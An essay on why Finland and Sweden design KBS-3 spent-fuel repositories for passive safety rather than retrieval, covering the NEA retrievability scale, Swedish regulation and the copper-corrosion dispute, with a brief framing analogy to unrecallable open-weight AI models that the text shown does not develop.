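# Why Finland and Sweden do not rely on retrieving disposed spent fuel, and what that implies for open-weight AI models

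## Deep disposal, passive safety and the meaning of retrievability

Finland and Sweden plan to seal the spent fuel from their nuclear power plants in copper canisters, bury the canisters 400 to 500 metres down in crystalline bedrock and leave them there. The Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company, SKB, has chosen a site at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast north of Stockholm. Its Finnish counterpart, Posiva, has chosen Olkiluoto, on the Finnish west coast. Both use the KBS-3 method, which the Swedish nuclear industry first presented in 1983. Once the last canister is in place, the companies will fill and seal the tunnels and shafts. From then on, the repository has to protect people without monitoring, maintenance or repair, which engineers call passive safety.

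Neither Finland's nor Sweden's disposal plan relies on retrieving the spent fuel. Some people find this hard to accept, and some countries, including France, require by law that earlier decisions stay open to change. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters are published, raise a similar problem because developers cannot recall downloaded copies. Any protection a model carries therefore has to work without the developer. To judge whether the Nordic reasoning also applies to these models, we first need to understand how it applies to spent fuel.

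### Spent fuel and its hazard

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily in ordinary reactors, so enrichment plants raise the share to three or four per cent. The reactor then uses up about three quarters of the uranium-235 over three to five years. SKB's *Choice of method* (2010) gives the composition of spent fuel as around 95 per cent uranium, just over four per cent fission products (the fragments of split atoms) and just over one per cent transuranics (elements heavier than uranium that form when uranium captures neutrons). Most of the transuranics are plutonium.

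SKB estimates that spent fuel takes about 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than the natural uranium used to make it. This is partly because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so about six per cent of it remains after 100,000. The fuel is still hazardous then, because natural uranium is itself radioactive and each tonne of fuel took several tonnes of it to make. Swedish regulation therefore requires that, after the repository closes, a representative member of the most exposed group face an annual risk of harm no greater than one in a million.

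After about a year of cooling at the power plant, Swedish fuel goes to Clab, a central store where it sits in pools of water. This works well as long as people cool the water, repair the building, guard the site and pay for it all. According to KASAM (2001), a report by the Swedish government's advisory council on nuclear waste, the International Atomic Energy Agency defines storage as placing waste somewhere with the intention of retrieving it, and disposal as placing it with no such intention, "although retrieval is technically possible".

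SKB rejected monitored storage as a permanent answer for spent fuel because it passes responsibility to future generations and cannot meet the long-term requirements on safety and radiation protection. The timescales support this view. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) expects people eventually to lose oversight and memory of a repository, either gradually or through an upheaval such as war. Its 2011 report *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* estimates that this will happen in hundreds or thousands of years, a small fraction of the time for which the fuel stays dangerous.

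### The KBS-3 barriers

A KBS-3 repository puts a series of barriers between the radioactive material and the surface. The first is the fuel itself, which consists of uranium dioxide pellets in zirconium alloy tubes. Neither material dissolves easily in water. A cast-iron insert holds the fuel, gives the canister its mechanical strength and shields some of the radiation.

A copper shell about five centimetres thick surrounds the insert. It is the primary barrier, meant to keep groundwater away from the fuel altogether. SKB chose copper because it resists corrosion very well without oxygen, and impurities in the surrounding clay use up the oxygen left over from construction. The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste (formerly KASAM) notes in its *Nuclear Waste State of the Art Report 2010* (2010) that the canister has to work for more than 100,000 years, by far the longest service anyone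 expects of an industrial product. Some researchers dispute whether copper is as durable in oxygen-free water as SKB assumes.

Bentonite, a natural clay that swells to several times its volume when it takes up water, surrounds the canister. Confined in the hole, it packs tight against the rock and slows the movement of water and anything dissolved in it. It keeps corrosive substances away from the copper, cushions the canister against small shifts in the rock and, if the canister leaks, holds back the radioactive material. The bedrock, the outermost barrier, keeps the waste far from people and gives the copper and clay a stable chemical environment. Radioactive substances that get into the rock's fractures tend to stick to mineral surfaces on the way up.

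Swedish rules require that the failure of any one barrier have only very limited consequences for the environment, and that the whole system provide the necessary safety after closure without monitoring or maintenance. A side effect of the barriers is that a canister that keeps its contents in one small, known place also makes it possible to dig them up. NEA makes the same point about geological repositories in general.

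### One canister, from the store to the distant future

How much work it would take to retrieve a canister depends on how far disposal has progressed. NEA developed a scale to show this during a project that ran from 2007 to 2011 and drew on 15 countries. A draft that the Council printed in 2010 was numbered from 0 to 5. The final version has stages numbered 1 to 6, and NEA published it as a leaflet annexed to the 2011 report and as a diagram in *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012). The scale is generic, so applying it to KBS-3 takes some interpretation.

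At stage 1 the waste is in a store designed so that staff can retrieve it by lifting it out. Safety depends mostly on active management.

Stage 2 begins when a machine lowers the canister into a hole in the floor of a deposition tunnel. Retrieval at this point means reversing that operation. The canister is under several hundred metres of rock, but people still manage and guard the tunnel. A KBS-3 canister spends very little time in this stage, because the bentonite goes into the hole as part of the same job.

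Once clay surrounds and covers the canister, it is at stage 3, which NEA describes as retrievable after underground preparations. In KBS-3 the preparation is mostly removing the bentonite clay. This gets harder as the clay takes up water and grips the canister, though SKB has freed a full-size canister at its underground laboratory at Äspö.

Crews then fill the deposition tunnel with blocks and pellets of compacted clay. At stage 4, retrieving the canister requires excavating the tunnel again before starting on the hole. The rest of the facility is still operating, however, with open shafts, ventilation and trained staff. NEA estimates that the whole sequence of decisions could last up to 100 years. Canisters in the same repository will be at different stages for much of that time, and the earliest could lie behind backfill for decades while crews emplace others nearby.

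Closure affects retrievability more than any earlier step. The operator seals the shafts and access tunnels, removes the surface buildings and withdraws the workforce. At stage 5, retrieval requires new access from the surface and new facilities to receive the spent fuel. KASAM mentions two routes, reopening the filled shafts or sinking new ones and approaching the canisters "from another side", and names the durability of the container and the heat around it as the main constraints. Retrieving more than a few packages would expose workers to radiation, and NEA says it should face the same public scrutiny and licensing as the original burial.

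After closure, governments can still keep records, put up markers and monitor the surroundings. Nuclear safeguards, the international controls against diverting material to weapons, also still apply. The Council notes that the safeguards obligation continues because the fuel could still be retrieved, and therefore stolen. Passive safety relieves later generations of maintaining the barriers, but not of every duty. The repository must still protect people from radiation even if later generations neglect their remaining duties.

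Stage 6 is the distant future, when radioactivity has fallen a great deal and the package is slowly degrading. Eventually only mining would recover the waste, and if material has migrated from where it was buried, the work would resemble extracting ore.

Retrieval never becomes impossible, but it gets more costly and difficult with each stage, as reliance on human control gives way to reliance on barriers. A European Commission report that KASAM summarises divides the same history into 13 periods and reaches the same conclusion, that retrieval is easier the earlier it is attempted. Both accounts are qualitative and give no cost or duration for any stage. Since nobody has yet closed a deep repository for spent fuel, their descriptions of the later stages rest on engineering judgement and experience from elsewhere.

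### Retrieval, retrievability and reversibility

Retrieval means bringing waste packages back to the surface, either to reuse their contents or to dispose of them another way. Retrievability is a property of a repository, the ability in principle to do this. A programme has reversibility if the people in charge can reconsider a decision and, when necessary, go back on it. Retrieving waste is one way to reverse a decision, but many reversals involve no waste, such as abandoning a site before any fuel arrives or switching to a different backfill.

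*Retrievability considerations for geological disposal*, by Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), uses "reversibility" more narrowly, for a design that lets the operator recover material by reversing the emplacement process. In NEA's terms, that is closer to retrievability at stage 2. Readers comparing national rules need to check which meaning each document uses.

NEA also uses these terms loosely. It describes geological disposal as always reversible in principle, even long after the containers have failed, given enough money and determination. Yet it also writes that retrievability implies making provisions for retrieval in advance. The weak sense of "retrievable" covers any repository that a rich and capable society could dig up, including a KBS-3 repository, while the strong sense covers only those designed to make retrieval easier. An argument over whether a repository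 "is retrievable" can go on for a long time if the two sides mean different senses.

SKB and Posiva do not plan to retrieve their canisters, but they have not made retrieval impossible, and the definition of disposal does not require them to. KASAM also warns that calling waste retrievable does not imply that anybody intends to retrieve it. Retrieval is at most a contingency in a disposal programme, and NEA holds that waste somebody does intend to retrieve should go into interim storage instead.

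Reversibility needs a procedure, and the usual one is stepwise decision-making. The organisation divides the project into stages and reviews the evidence before each one, whereas older practice fixed every detail of a large engineering project at the start. After a review, the organisation can continue as planned, modify the path, go back, or re-evaluate. NEA calls the moments for review hold points and recommends agreeing the criteria beforehand, because an improvised reversal looks arbitrary and breeds mistrust.

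The natural hold points in a repository come after a canister is emplaced, after the tunnel is backfilled, and before closure. At each one, the developer presents an updated safety case, the documented argument and evidence that the facility is safe enough for the next decision. The safety case should improve each time, because the developer learns about the rock by excavating it and about the equipment by using it. The industry is familiar with this method. For example, Swedish authorities licensed the expansion of Clab in steps, which took about ten years from application to routine operation.

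NEA acknowledges that flexibility shrinks as the work proceeds and says the public should be told this from the start. The aim is to keep the effort of any necessary reversal reasonable, but what counts as reasonable is quite different at stage 2 and at stage 5.

### Retrievability as a safety, political or ethical requirement

Countries that require retrievability do so for different reasons, which the Council divides into safety, social or political, and ethical. The distinction matters because the same rule can make sense for one of these reasons but not for another.

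Before closure, a canister may jam or suffer damage on its way into the hole, and the operator then needs to be able to take it out. Some national programmes require retrievability in this period for that reason. NEA found no national programme that requires it after closure as a basic safety feature. If a repository were safe only because people could empty it, those people would have to notice a fault, know what was down there, and have the skills and money to act, perhaps thousands of years from now. Disposal is supposed to end that dependence on future care. NEA therefore insists that regulators license a repository as safe without taking retrievability into account, and that the ability to retrieve waste does not justify going ahead with a project whose passive safety is in doubt.

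Political requirements for retrievability are about public confidence. According to the Council, retrievability in France, Japan, Canada and the United States is closely connected with whether people will accept a repository at all, though acceptance should not be confused with long-term safety. NEA suspects that much of the pressure for retrievability comes from a wish to avoid irreversible steps or to keep a say in later decisions, so it is unclear that people mainly want an easy way to get waste out. If NEA is right, a good stepwise process with real hold points may satisfy them better than a buffer that is easier to remove.

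The ethical case for retrievability rests on the freedom of future generations, who might want the energy still in the fuel or know a better way of dealing with it. The more effort and money retrieval takes, the less that freedom is worth, so this argument favours the strong sense of retrievability, with provisions for retrieval built in. But the present generation also has a duty not to leave them with the burden of looking after the fuel.

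Some measures help both retrieval and safety. NEA lists more durable containers among the measures that make retrieval easier, and a longer-lasting canister also improves safety. Leaving the galleries open for longer makes retrieval easier too, but the repository needs ventilation, upkeep and guards for as long as they stay open. In 2008, NEA's waste committee gave safety priority in such cases, concluding that provisions for reversibility and retrievability "must not jeopardise long-term safety".

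## Sweden: retrieval allowed but not required

In 1987 the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, then called KASAM, held a seminar on ethics and nuclear waste, where people from several disciplines discussed how to make decisions under uncertainty. The seminar produced the principle that the design of a final repository should "render controls and corrective measures unnecessary, but not impossible". Both the Council and SKB have cited this principle since.

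The first part spares later generations the work of looking after the waste, and the second lets them take over responsibility for it if they want to. KASAM also reasoned that people make mistakes, so it must be possible to repair a repository that does not work as expected. In its 2001 report, it took this to mean that the waste should be retrievable. Swedish regulators have allowed developers to provide for retrieval, under conditions, but have not required it.

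### Two readings of the 1987 principle

The Council reads the principle as a reason to design for retrieval, because later generations must be free to take the spent fuel out and use it as a resource. It thinks the repository's design requirements should provide for retrieval more clearly than they do.

SKB has always held that KBS-3 neither presumes nor excludes retrieval. In its 2007 application to build the fuel encapsulation plant, SKB cited the 1987 principle in support of a repository that stays safe without maintenance or monitoring. Its research programmes mention no extensive measures to make retrieval easier.

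The disagreement is over the words "not impossible". A KBS-3 repository satisfies them in the weak sense of retrievability, but the Council needs the strong sense, in which provisions for retrieval are built in. The literal wording favours SKB, since retrieval can be expensive and still possible. But the seminar also formulated two aims, which included reparability and "provision for change". SKB does not seem to provide for change after closure if it adds nothing to a design chosen for other reasons.

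SKB has also changed its name for the facility, though accounts differ on when. According to the Council, SKB replaced "deep repository" with "final repository" in the mid-1990s, after the nuclear safety regulator of the time had put safety first. But KASAM wrote in 2001 that SKB still used "deep repository" in most contexts, and that the term implied people would be able to take the fuel back. In 1999 Olof Söderberg, the government's special adviser on nuclear waste, had defined a deep repository as a kind of interim store that already meets the requirements for final disposal, but becomes final disposal only through a later decision to close it. On that view, nobody has to settle the question of retrieval when the first canister is deposited.

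### The regulations

Sweden's Nuclear Activities Act of 1984 makes reactor owners responsible for disposing of their waste safely and contains no provision on retrievability. Until 2008, the Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) regulated nuclear safety and the Radiation Protection Authority (SSI) regulated radiation protection, and each wrote its own detailed rules on disposal. The single agency that replaced them reissued both sets, so there are two largely overlapping regulations. The passage on retrieval happens to be section 8 in each.

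The radiation protection regulation, SSMFS 2008:37, carried over SSI's rules of 1998 and 2005. Under section 8, which the Council reproduces, developers must design a repository primarily for its protective capability. They must also describe how any measures to ease access or hinder intrusion affect that capability.

The safety regulation, SSMFS 2008:21, replaced a 2002 SKI regulation and came into force on 1 February 2009. Section 8 requires the developer to analyse the safety impact of any measure that makes monitoring or retrieval easier, or access harder, and to report it to the authority (Swedish Radiation Safety Authority [SSM], 2009).

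SSM's general advice on applying the regulation confirms that developers may take measures during construction and operation whose main purpose is to make retrieval easier, either in the operating period or after closure. The safety analysis should show that such measures have "a minor and negligible impact on repository safety" or improve it, compared with a repository built without them.

A developer who followed the advice could not accept a small but real loss of protection in return for much easier retrieval, however highly later generations might value the option. The threshold is advice, worded with "should", and the binding rules require only analysis and reporting. Still, a developer who ignored the advice would have to persuade the regulator that wrote it. The same test applies to measures that make access harder, so the rules do not favour sealing the fuel in as tightly as possible.

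SSM requires a safety analysis before construction, before operation and before closure, and the analysis must cover at least 10,000 years. A measure that makes retrieval easier in 2080 must therefore remain harmless for thousands of years after anyone is likely to use it.

SKB prepared its licence application for the repository, submitted in 2011, under these rules. The Council inferred from them that retrieval must be possible until final closure, because the advice on section 1 assumes that the operator will monitor and maintain the repository until then. That inference seems to go beyond the text, since the advice does not mention retrieval. The regulation requires the operator to report any barrier defect found during construction or operation without unnecessary delay, and fixing a defect could well involve lifting a canister, but the regulation prescribes no particular remedy. Elsewhere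 in the same report, the Council concludes that retrieval is not a necessary performance criterion under the rules, which is the better reading.

### SKB's own requirement before closure

SKB noted in its 2007 research programme that no formal requirement obliged it to make canisters retrievable after closure. It did set itself a requirement for the period before closure, which the Council quotes. The design must allow crews to retrieve canisters until the repository closes, provided that the technical solutions do not compromise long-term performance. SKB was considering both problems with a single canister during emplacement and the possibility that it might have to retrieve a large number later in the operating period. People would also need the retrieval technology if they came to prefer another way of disposing of the fuel or using it.

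SKB also took retrieval into account when it compared KBS-3 with other ways of burying fuel in crystalline rock. One alternative, called Long Tunnels, would have put the canisters in a few parallel tunnels several kilometres long. This would have required much less excavation, but SKB saw a disadvantage in that a damaged canister would be much harder to retrieve than in KBS-3. SKB has since developed a variant of KBS-3 with horizontal canisters in much shorter tunnels, partly to keep the environmental advantage of less excavation without making retrieval so difficult.

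KASAM reported in 2001 that SKB planned to build the repository in two stages. In the first, SKB would emplace about 400 canisters, roughly 10 per cent of the total, starting around 2015 and taking about five years. It would then evaluate the experience and build the rest only if continuing was suitable and acceptable. Söderberg, in a paper for a 1999 international seminar held by KASAM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at Saltsjöbaden, assumed a longer demonstration period of ten years.

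SKB's 2008 cost plan postponed the first canister to 2023, and the government did not grant SKB's permit until 2022. But in 2010 the Council was still referring to a demonstration period, and this idea gives the pre-closure requirement much of its practical purpose, because SKB might have to retrieve hundreds of canisters if the evaluation went badly. Söderberg thought the polluter-pays principle would clearly apply to a retrieval at that stage, so the generation that used the electricity would bear the cost.

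The Council thought SKB had done little to prepare for retrieval. Beyond the test at Äspö, it found no provision for retrieval in the programmes and no systematic plan for the different phases and parts of the repository. The Council had asked for an analysis of safety during a possible retrieval in its review of SKB's 2004 programme, and six years later it had not received one. SKI, the regulator, cited its own regulations in its 2005 and 2008 reviews and raised no objection. The Council admitted that it had not criticised SKB's handling of the subject either.

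### Arguments against a requirement

The Council relies on a 2001 NEA study for the general arguments on both sides. Most of the objections are about long-term safety, and some count much more than others against a legal requirement itself.

An operator who keeps tunnels open or follows a more complicated plan to allow retrieval may end up sealing the repository badly. The Belgian design puts waste in galleries in a clay layer about 230 metres down. According to KASAM, Belgian engineers expect that if the galleries stay open for about a century, oxygen could corrode the containers and acidify the clay, water would drain out of the surrounding ground, and the clay would slowly squeeze in on the galleries. They did not expect any of these problems to be insurmountable, but all of them needed more research, particularly the corrosion. In Britain, the waste company Nirex treated about 100 years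 as a practical limit for its planned intermediate-level waste vaults, because after that people would need to enter the vaults to maintain the rock supports, and the radiation would keep them out.

KBS-3 is less exposed to these problems because crews pack clay around each canister almost at once, so a delay in closure would mostly affect the main tunnels and shafts. The objection therefore applies to a rule that postpones closure, but hardly at all to a rule that canisters must be retrievable while the repository is open anyway. It also applies to a buffer that is easier to remove, since the swelling that makes the clay hard to get out also seals the hole. The Council said only that provisions for retrieval after closure may conflict with long-term safety. It left open whether they actually do, and noted the view that a repository could meet both strict safety requirements and a retrievability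 requirement.

A different kind of objection is that retrievability burdens later generations. According to KASAM, Jensen and Westerlind, two officials from the Swedish authorities, said at Saltsjöbaden that it can mean radiation doses to workers, a continued risk of accidental releases, money set aside for running costs and continued reliance on institutions. Because of this burden, Anne-Marie Thunberg, an ethicist and KASAM member, thought it unacceptable to prolong storage at the surface. She argued for keeping retrieval possible but also for giving later generations a repository they can close, since being able to finish the job is part of their freedom. The difficulty she saw is that only one generation can ever choose to close it.

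In a study for their government, Dutch environmental groups started from the same concern but reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that nobody can take responsibility for hundreds of thousands of years, so each generation should manage the waste, make its own decisions, and pass the waste, knowledge and resources on to the next. They therefore recommended a surface facility from which the waste could always be retrieved. But they conceded that neither the institutions in charge nor society as a whole could be relied on to stay stable for that long, and concluded that they had no real solution.

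Their result shows how much the burden depends on what people have to do to keep retrieval possible. Running a store for ever is an enormous burden, which the Dutch groups could not justify. Inheriting a durable canister in a known place puts no burden on people until they decide to retrieve it. Requiring only this would mostly burden the present generation, which has to pay for the design.

Political instability is the main reason not to leave a repository open longer than necessary. War or economic collapse could cause an operator to abandon the site with the shafts unsealed. NEA's study adds that provisions for retrieval could encourage irresponsible attempts to get at the waste in such times, when nobody is guarding it. The Belgian work led to the conclusion that final closure is an absolute safety requirement for this reason, even though keeping the repository open for 100 years looked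 feasible. SSM advises developers to analyse what would happen if a repository were left unclosed and unmonitored.

However, some of that risk exists even without a retrievability rule. SKB's 2008 plan was to deposit the last canister in 2054 or 2069, depending on how long the reactors ran, and to close the repository between 2069 and 2084. The Council mentions another estimate of 2100. A repository that opened in 2023 would therefore have held spent fuel behind unsealed shafts for at least about half a century. Keeping canisters retrievable during those decades adds no danger unless the rule also delays closure, for example by requiring another fifty-year wait.

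The last objection is that easier retrieval also means easier theft. The plutonium in spent fuel becomes easier to extract after several decades, once the radiation has fallen. An IAEA advisory group recommended in 1988 that safeguards continue after closure, and a later IAEA project worked out how inspectors could monitor a closed repository through unannounced visits, satellite or aerial images, and seismic instruments that detect digging. KASAM explains that inspectors would check that nobody had disturbed the site, since they could no longer check the fuel itself.

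All of this applies to a KBS-3 repository whether or not the law mentions retrieval. SKB argues that the excavation a thief would need is too large to conceal. The objection is stronger as a criticism of KBS-3 itself. SKB also studied deep boreholes, in which canisters would lie several thousand metres down, and granted that their one advantage would be better protection against intrusion. It weighed this against the risk of a canister sticking and breaking on the way down, the lack of control over each step, and the depth, at which neither canister nor clay could be expected to last, so that safety would depend mainly on slow-moving groundwater.

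According to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017), Left Party and Green members of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, pointed out in motions in 2000 that a repository cannot be both inaccessible and retrievable, and that the ranking of these two aims would decide between boreholes and KBS-3. They asked for an open discussion of the priorities, but the Riksdag rejected both motions. It also rejected a 2006 motion in which the Greens asked for an investigation of boreholes, partly because boreholes would make retrieval harder, which the Greens wanted. Sweden never formally ranked the two aims. It got a method that allows retrieval because SKB preferred KBS-3 for other reasons.

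### Arguments for a requirement

The most practical reason to keep canisters retrievable is that someone may discover a flaw after emplacement, or safety standards may become stricter. Toverud and Wingefors, two members of SKI's staff, made a strong case for this at Saltsjöbaden. They thought a repository might not perform as intended during operation, so they wanted its design to take retrieval into account. They also wanted a demonstration of retrieval to be a condition for siting or building a repository, a condition SKI's rules did not include. They insisted that discussions of retrievability make clear that it did not stem from doubts about the repository's safety.

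Abel González, then head of radiation and waste safety at the IAEA, asked the same seminar the sceptics' question of why disposal needs to be retrievable if it is so safe. A partial answer is that retrieval during operation is ordinary quality control, like being able to take apart a machine one has just assembled. This answer is weaker for the period after closure.

After closure, it would be hard to find out that anything was wrong. KASAM raised this problem in 2001 and described one technique, in which acoustic sensors a few metres below the surface locate cracking, drilling or blasting in hard rock far beneath them. The sensors were expected to last up to 50 years and would be of little use for detecting slow corrosion. Problems are much easier to detect before closure, when there are people and instruments underground and the operator has to report defects. The argument for retrieval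 based on late discovery of a problem is therefore strong for the operating period and weak afterwards, even though the dispute over copper corrosion is unresolved.

Another argument is that spent fuel might become valuable. It still holds most of its energy, and it contains palladium, rhodium and other elements that might become useful. The Council considered fourth-generation reactors, which could use long-lived waste as fuel, and cited a forecast by the physicist Ane Håkansson that commercial ones might be running by 2040 to 2050. It also noted that the fuel would first need reprocessing, which separates out plutonium and so conflicts with the aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. By 2017 the Council was more cautious, describing the development of these reactors as slow because of significant technical difficulties and high costs. SKB told the court examining its application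 that it did not consider reprocessing in new plants economically defensible. It added that if Sweden did invest in advanced reactors, the existing fuel would contain more plutonium than Sweden needed to start them.

Even if the forecasts are right, they do not show that SKB should design for retrieval now. The Council observes that the cost of retrieval after closure is hardest to bear when the repository has turned out to be unsafe, because nobody gains anything from the fuel. When people want the fuel for its energy, the benefit can offset the cost. The Council describes retrieval in that case as traditional mining, assuming that the canisters are intact. A society that could afford a new fleet of reactors could probably afford the mine too, so the fuel's possible energy value gives the present generation less reason to pay for easier access than the possibility of faults does.

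Better treatment might also become available. Partitioning and transmutation would separate the long-lived substances from the spent fuel and bombard them with neutrons to turn them into shorter-lived ones. The Council believed this could mean the waste needs isolation for less than 1,000 years instead of hundreds of thousands. It first argued in 2004 that the technique was a matter for future generations and no reason to interrupt or postpone the Swedish programme, but that the possibility of using it strengthened the case for a retrievable design. It still held these views in 2010.

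SKB is more sceptical. It estimates that transmuting the existing Swedish fuel would take 100 years or more in facilities that do not yet exist, and that some long-lived waste would still need a repository. If SKB is right, transmutation is a poor reason to dig up fuel that is already behind working barriers. The experts at Saltsjöbaden also thought it very unlikely that anyone would retrieve waste just to move it to another repository while the first one was working.

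Public trust is another consideration. Since 1987, the SOM Institute at the University of Gothenburg has asked Swedes whether they prefer accessible or permanent disposal of nuclear waste. The Council charts the answers up to 2008, by which time more people chose accessible disposal than permanent. It calls this the preference of "a large majority" of the Swedish people, but its own figures show that accessible disposal was the most popular answer without having a majority. About a third of respondents had no opinion, and the chart's scale ends at 45 per cent.

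Among respondents, men, people under 30, the highly educated and residents of big cities were more inclined towards accessible disposal, while women, people over 60, the less educated and people in the countryside preferred permanent disposal. Opponents of nuclear power also preferred permanent disposal to a greater extent than others. This fits badly with KASAM's 2001 explanation for the growing interest in retrievability, which was that people distrusted the industry and were reluctant to abandon a repository after closure. By 2010 the Council suggested that a more positive attitude to nuclear power might explain the change. If that is right, many of those who wanted access were thinking of the fuel as a resource, and a promise of retrievability would do little to win over the people most opposed to nuclear power.

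The Council reported in 2017 that the public had become less positive about retrievability after 2010. In its 2013 survey of members of the Riksdag, slightly more than half of the 200 who responded wanted a design that allows retrieval. The survey results do not include their reasons, so it is unclear whether they meant retrievability in the weak sense, which KBS-3 already meets, or a repository with special provisions.

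### The Council's position in 2010

In 2010 the Council asked for retrievability to have a higher status in the Swedish programme, within limits. It considered retrieval before closure compatible with safety and the freedom of later generations. It thought provisions for retrieval could also strengthen long-term safety, since the operator could remove canisters with design flaws discovered after emplacement, or move canisters to better holes in another tunnel. The Council also regarded retrievability as important for winning public confidence.

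The Council would not accept demands to postpone closure, however. It acknowledged that some circumstances might justify a delay, but said the demonstration period should last no longer than the operator needs to prove that the repository is reliable. Its two main reasons were that nobody can be sure how society will develop, and that finishing on schedule is important to avoid leaving the next generation an unfair burden. It also held that after final closure, safety and nuclear safeguards must take priority over later generations' freedom of choice.

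This is much narrower than the Council's reading of the 1987 principle in the same report. There, the freedom to retrieve the fuel as a resource was a reason for clearer provisions for retrieval in the design. The conclusions put long-term safety ahead of that freedom once the shafts are sealed, which is when such provisions would matter most. In practice the Council ended up close to SKB. Both wanted canisters to be retrievable before closure but would not compromise long-term safety to keep them retrievable afterwards. They still differed over how much preparation retrievability before closure requires.

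The Council had expected SKB to explain in its application what reversibility and stepwise decisions would mean in each phase of the project. But the application does not discuss retrieval as an alternative, and the Council commented on this to the court in 2012. In 2017, the Council noted that retrievability had not been on the Riksdag's agenda for ten years.

### Ownership and licences after closure

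Even if engineers could easily reopen a repository, nobody would necessarily have the right to do so. As the Council described Swedish law in 2010, the reactor owners must dispose of their fuel safely, and they have commissioned SKB to do the work. Their duty under the Nuclear Activities Act ends with the repository's final closure. After approving the closure, SSM decides whether they have fulfilled that duty. An owner whose reactor has shut down permanently can then cease to exist as a company. SKB remains liable for longer because the Environmental Code requires it, as the operator, to remedy environmental damage. If nobody else can or will take responsibility for safety, the state must do so under a 1997 international convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste.

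Responsibility for safety does not bring ownership. The Council thought it might be appropriate for the fuel and the land above it to pass to the state at that point, but warned against assuming that they would. The fuel could be worth a great deal in future, and parent companies of the former reactor owners or later owners of the land might claim it.

Disputes could also begin before closure. Crews might seal one reactor owner's part of the repository after it has deposited all its fuel, while other owners are still filling theirs. The first owner may then count as having met its obligations, and could object if another company wanted to reopen the area and retrieve the canisters. If SKB or one of the companies went bankrupt, the state and the other companies would have to work out what claims they had on the land and the fuel.

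Anyone who did establish a right to the fuel would still need a new licence under both the Nuclear Activities Act and the Environmental Code. A design requirement could make a canister easier to reach, but it would settle none of these questions, including who owns the canister. Söderberg considered a retrieval about 50 years after closure and concluded that the people living at the time would have to pay for it, because the government would presumably have declared by then that the power companies had met their responsibilities. He did not think this unfair, because it would not be reasonable for the present generation to set money aside for something that careful study had found very unlikely to happen.

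## Sweden: the dispute over copper corrosion

SKB's canister design assumes that copper hardly corrodes without oxygen. Gunnar Hultqvist and Peter Szakálos of the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm challenged that assumption in papers published in 2007 and 2009. If they are right, canisters will start to fail within centuries, when the repository is sealed and the fuel is still very dangerous, and nobody has planned a remedy. The dispute is therefore the hardest test of relying on barriers alone. It continued throughout the licensing process and had not ended when the Swedish government gave SKB its permit in 2022.

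### Copper in oxygen-free water

Chemists already knew that copper corrodes without oxygen if the water contains sulphide. In one reaction, 2Cu + H⁺ + HS⁻ → Cu₂S + H₂, the copper turns into copper sulphide and hydrogen gas forms. SKB therefore limits the sulphur content of the bentonite. Hultqvist and Szakálos claimed that copper also corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water.

The Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste set out Hultqvist and Szakálos's argument in 2010. They said that copper atoms pass electrons to hydrogen ions in the water, leaving hydrogen and a corrosion product they had not identified. The Council wrote the reaction as Cu + H₂O ⇌ CuOH + ½H₂, with a question mark after the CuOH. The double arrow means the reaction can run both ways, so a build-up of hydrogen holds it back. But if the hydrogen escapes, they argued, corrosion can continue for as long as there is water. Some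 of the hydrogen could also dissolve in the copper and make it brittle.

Hultqvist had first reported hydrogen from copper in pure water in 1986. He and Szakálos used the later experiments to estimate a corrosion rate several orders of magnitude above SKB's, and they predicted that the canisters could corrode in a few hundred years and lose mechanical strength even sooner. They also pointed to copper coins from the warship *Vasa*, which sank outside Stockholm in 1628 and lay in the mud until 1961. The coins were badly corroded, and Hultqvist and Szakálos thought the oxygen-free mud closely resembled a repository. SKB replied that the mud was full of impurities, including sulphide, so the coins were not evidence of how copper behaves in pure water. That objection seems fair, but it does not apply to the laboratory results.

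On 16 November 2009 the Council held an international workshop in Stockholm with four invited experts. They agreed that published thermodynamic data did not support spontaneous oxidation of copper in oxygen-free water, and that the idea conflicted with accepted knowledge. Most of them also questioned the KTH researchers' interpretation of their experiments. Still, the workshop's conclusion was that the results might be correct and that further investigations were needed. One expert also wanted a more critical review of SKB's conclusions, with a model of how corrosion proceeds as temperature, acidity, sulphide and hydrogen pressure change over time.

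How far the corrosion could go depends on what the unidentified product is. If it is a thin film on the metal, the reaction should slow down as the film covers the surface, provided water cannot flow freely to the copper. Earlier research supported a surface reaction of this kind, which would produce the hydrogen that Hultqvist measured. If the product is a separate, stable substance, the corrosion could continue deep into the metal. Detecting hydrogen does not settle the dispute, because both explanations predict it.

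The Council was open-minded but thought nobody could yet draw conclusions about canisters with five-centimetre-thick copper walls, packed in clay, from small pieces of copper in beakers of water. It was not satisfied with SKB's evidence either. In a long-running test at the Äspö laboratory, SKB had buried heated copper tubes in bentonite and found corrosion products several centimetres into the clay. The test was designed to study the clay, and the copper could have corroded before or after the oxygen ran out, so the results could support completely different hypotheses. The Council asked for a study focused on copper in repository conditions, with and without oxygen.

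SKB considered corrosion in pure water mainly a question for the scientific community. It saw its own job as showing that KBS-3 would be safe even if copper corroded as fast as the KTH researchers said. That approach is reasonable for a system with several barriers, but the Council wanted SKB to demonstrate this in the safety assessment.

### Corrosion in SKB's own safety assessment

Strömberg and Dverstorp (2014), who work for SSM, write in *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* that SKB's assessment allows for some canisters to corrode through. After a future ice age, groundwater with very little salt could reach a few of the holes. Bentonite disperses in such water, and a fast enough flow could carry the clay away and expose the copper. In the holes with the most flow and the most sulphide, the sulphide could then corrode through the shell.

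Corrosion of canisters that had lost their surrounding clay was the main contributor to the risk that SKB calculated. The only other contributor was an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more that shifts the rock across a deposition hole and shears the canister. SKB saw large margins against corrosion where the clay stayed intact. The dispute is therefore about how many canisters fail and when. It also shows how much the barriers depend on each other, since the copper is most exposed where the clay has gone.

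The best defence against this kind of failure is for SKB to reject holes with high groundwater flow before placing canisters in them. This would reduce the risk far more than a thicker copper shell, though SKB still had to work out how to apply such a rule in practice. Strömberg and Dverstorp expected some uncertainty to remain whatever SKB did, because nobody can predict groundwater chemistry precisely that far ahead. For example, microbes might produce extra sulphide, in the worst case right at the copper surface.

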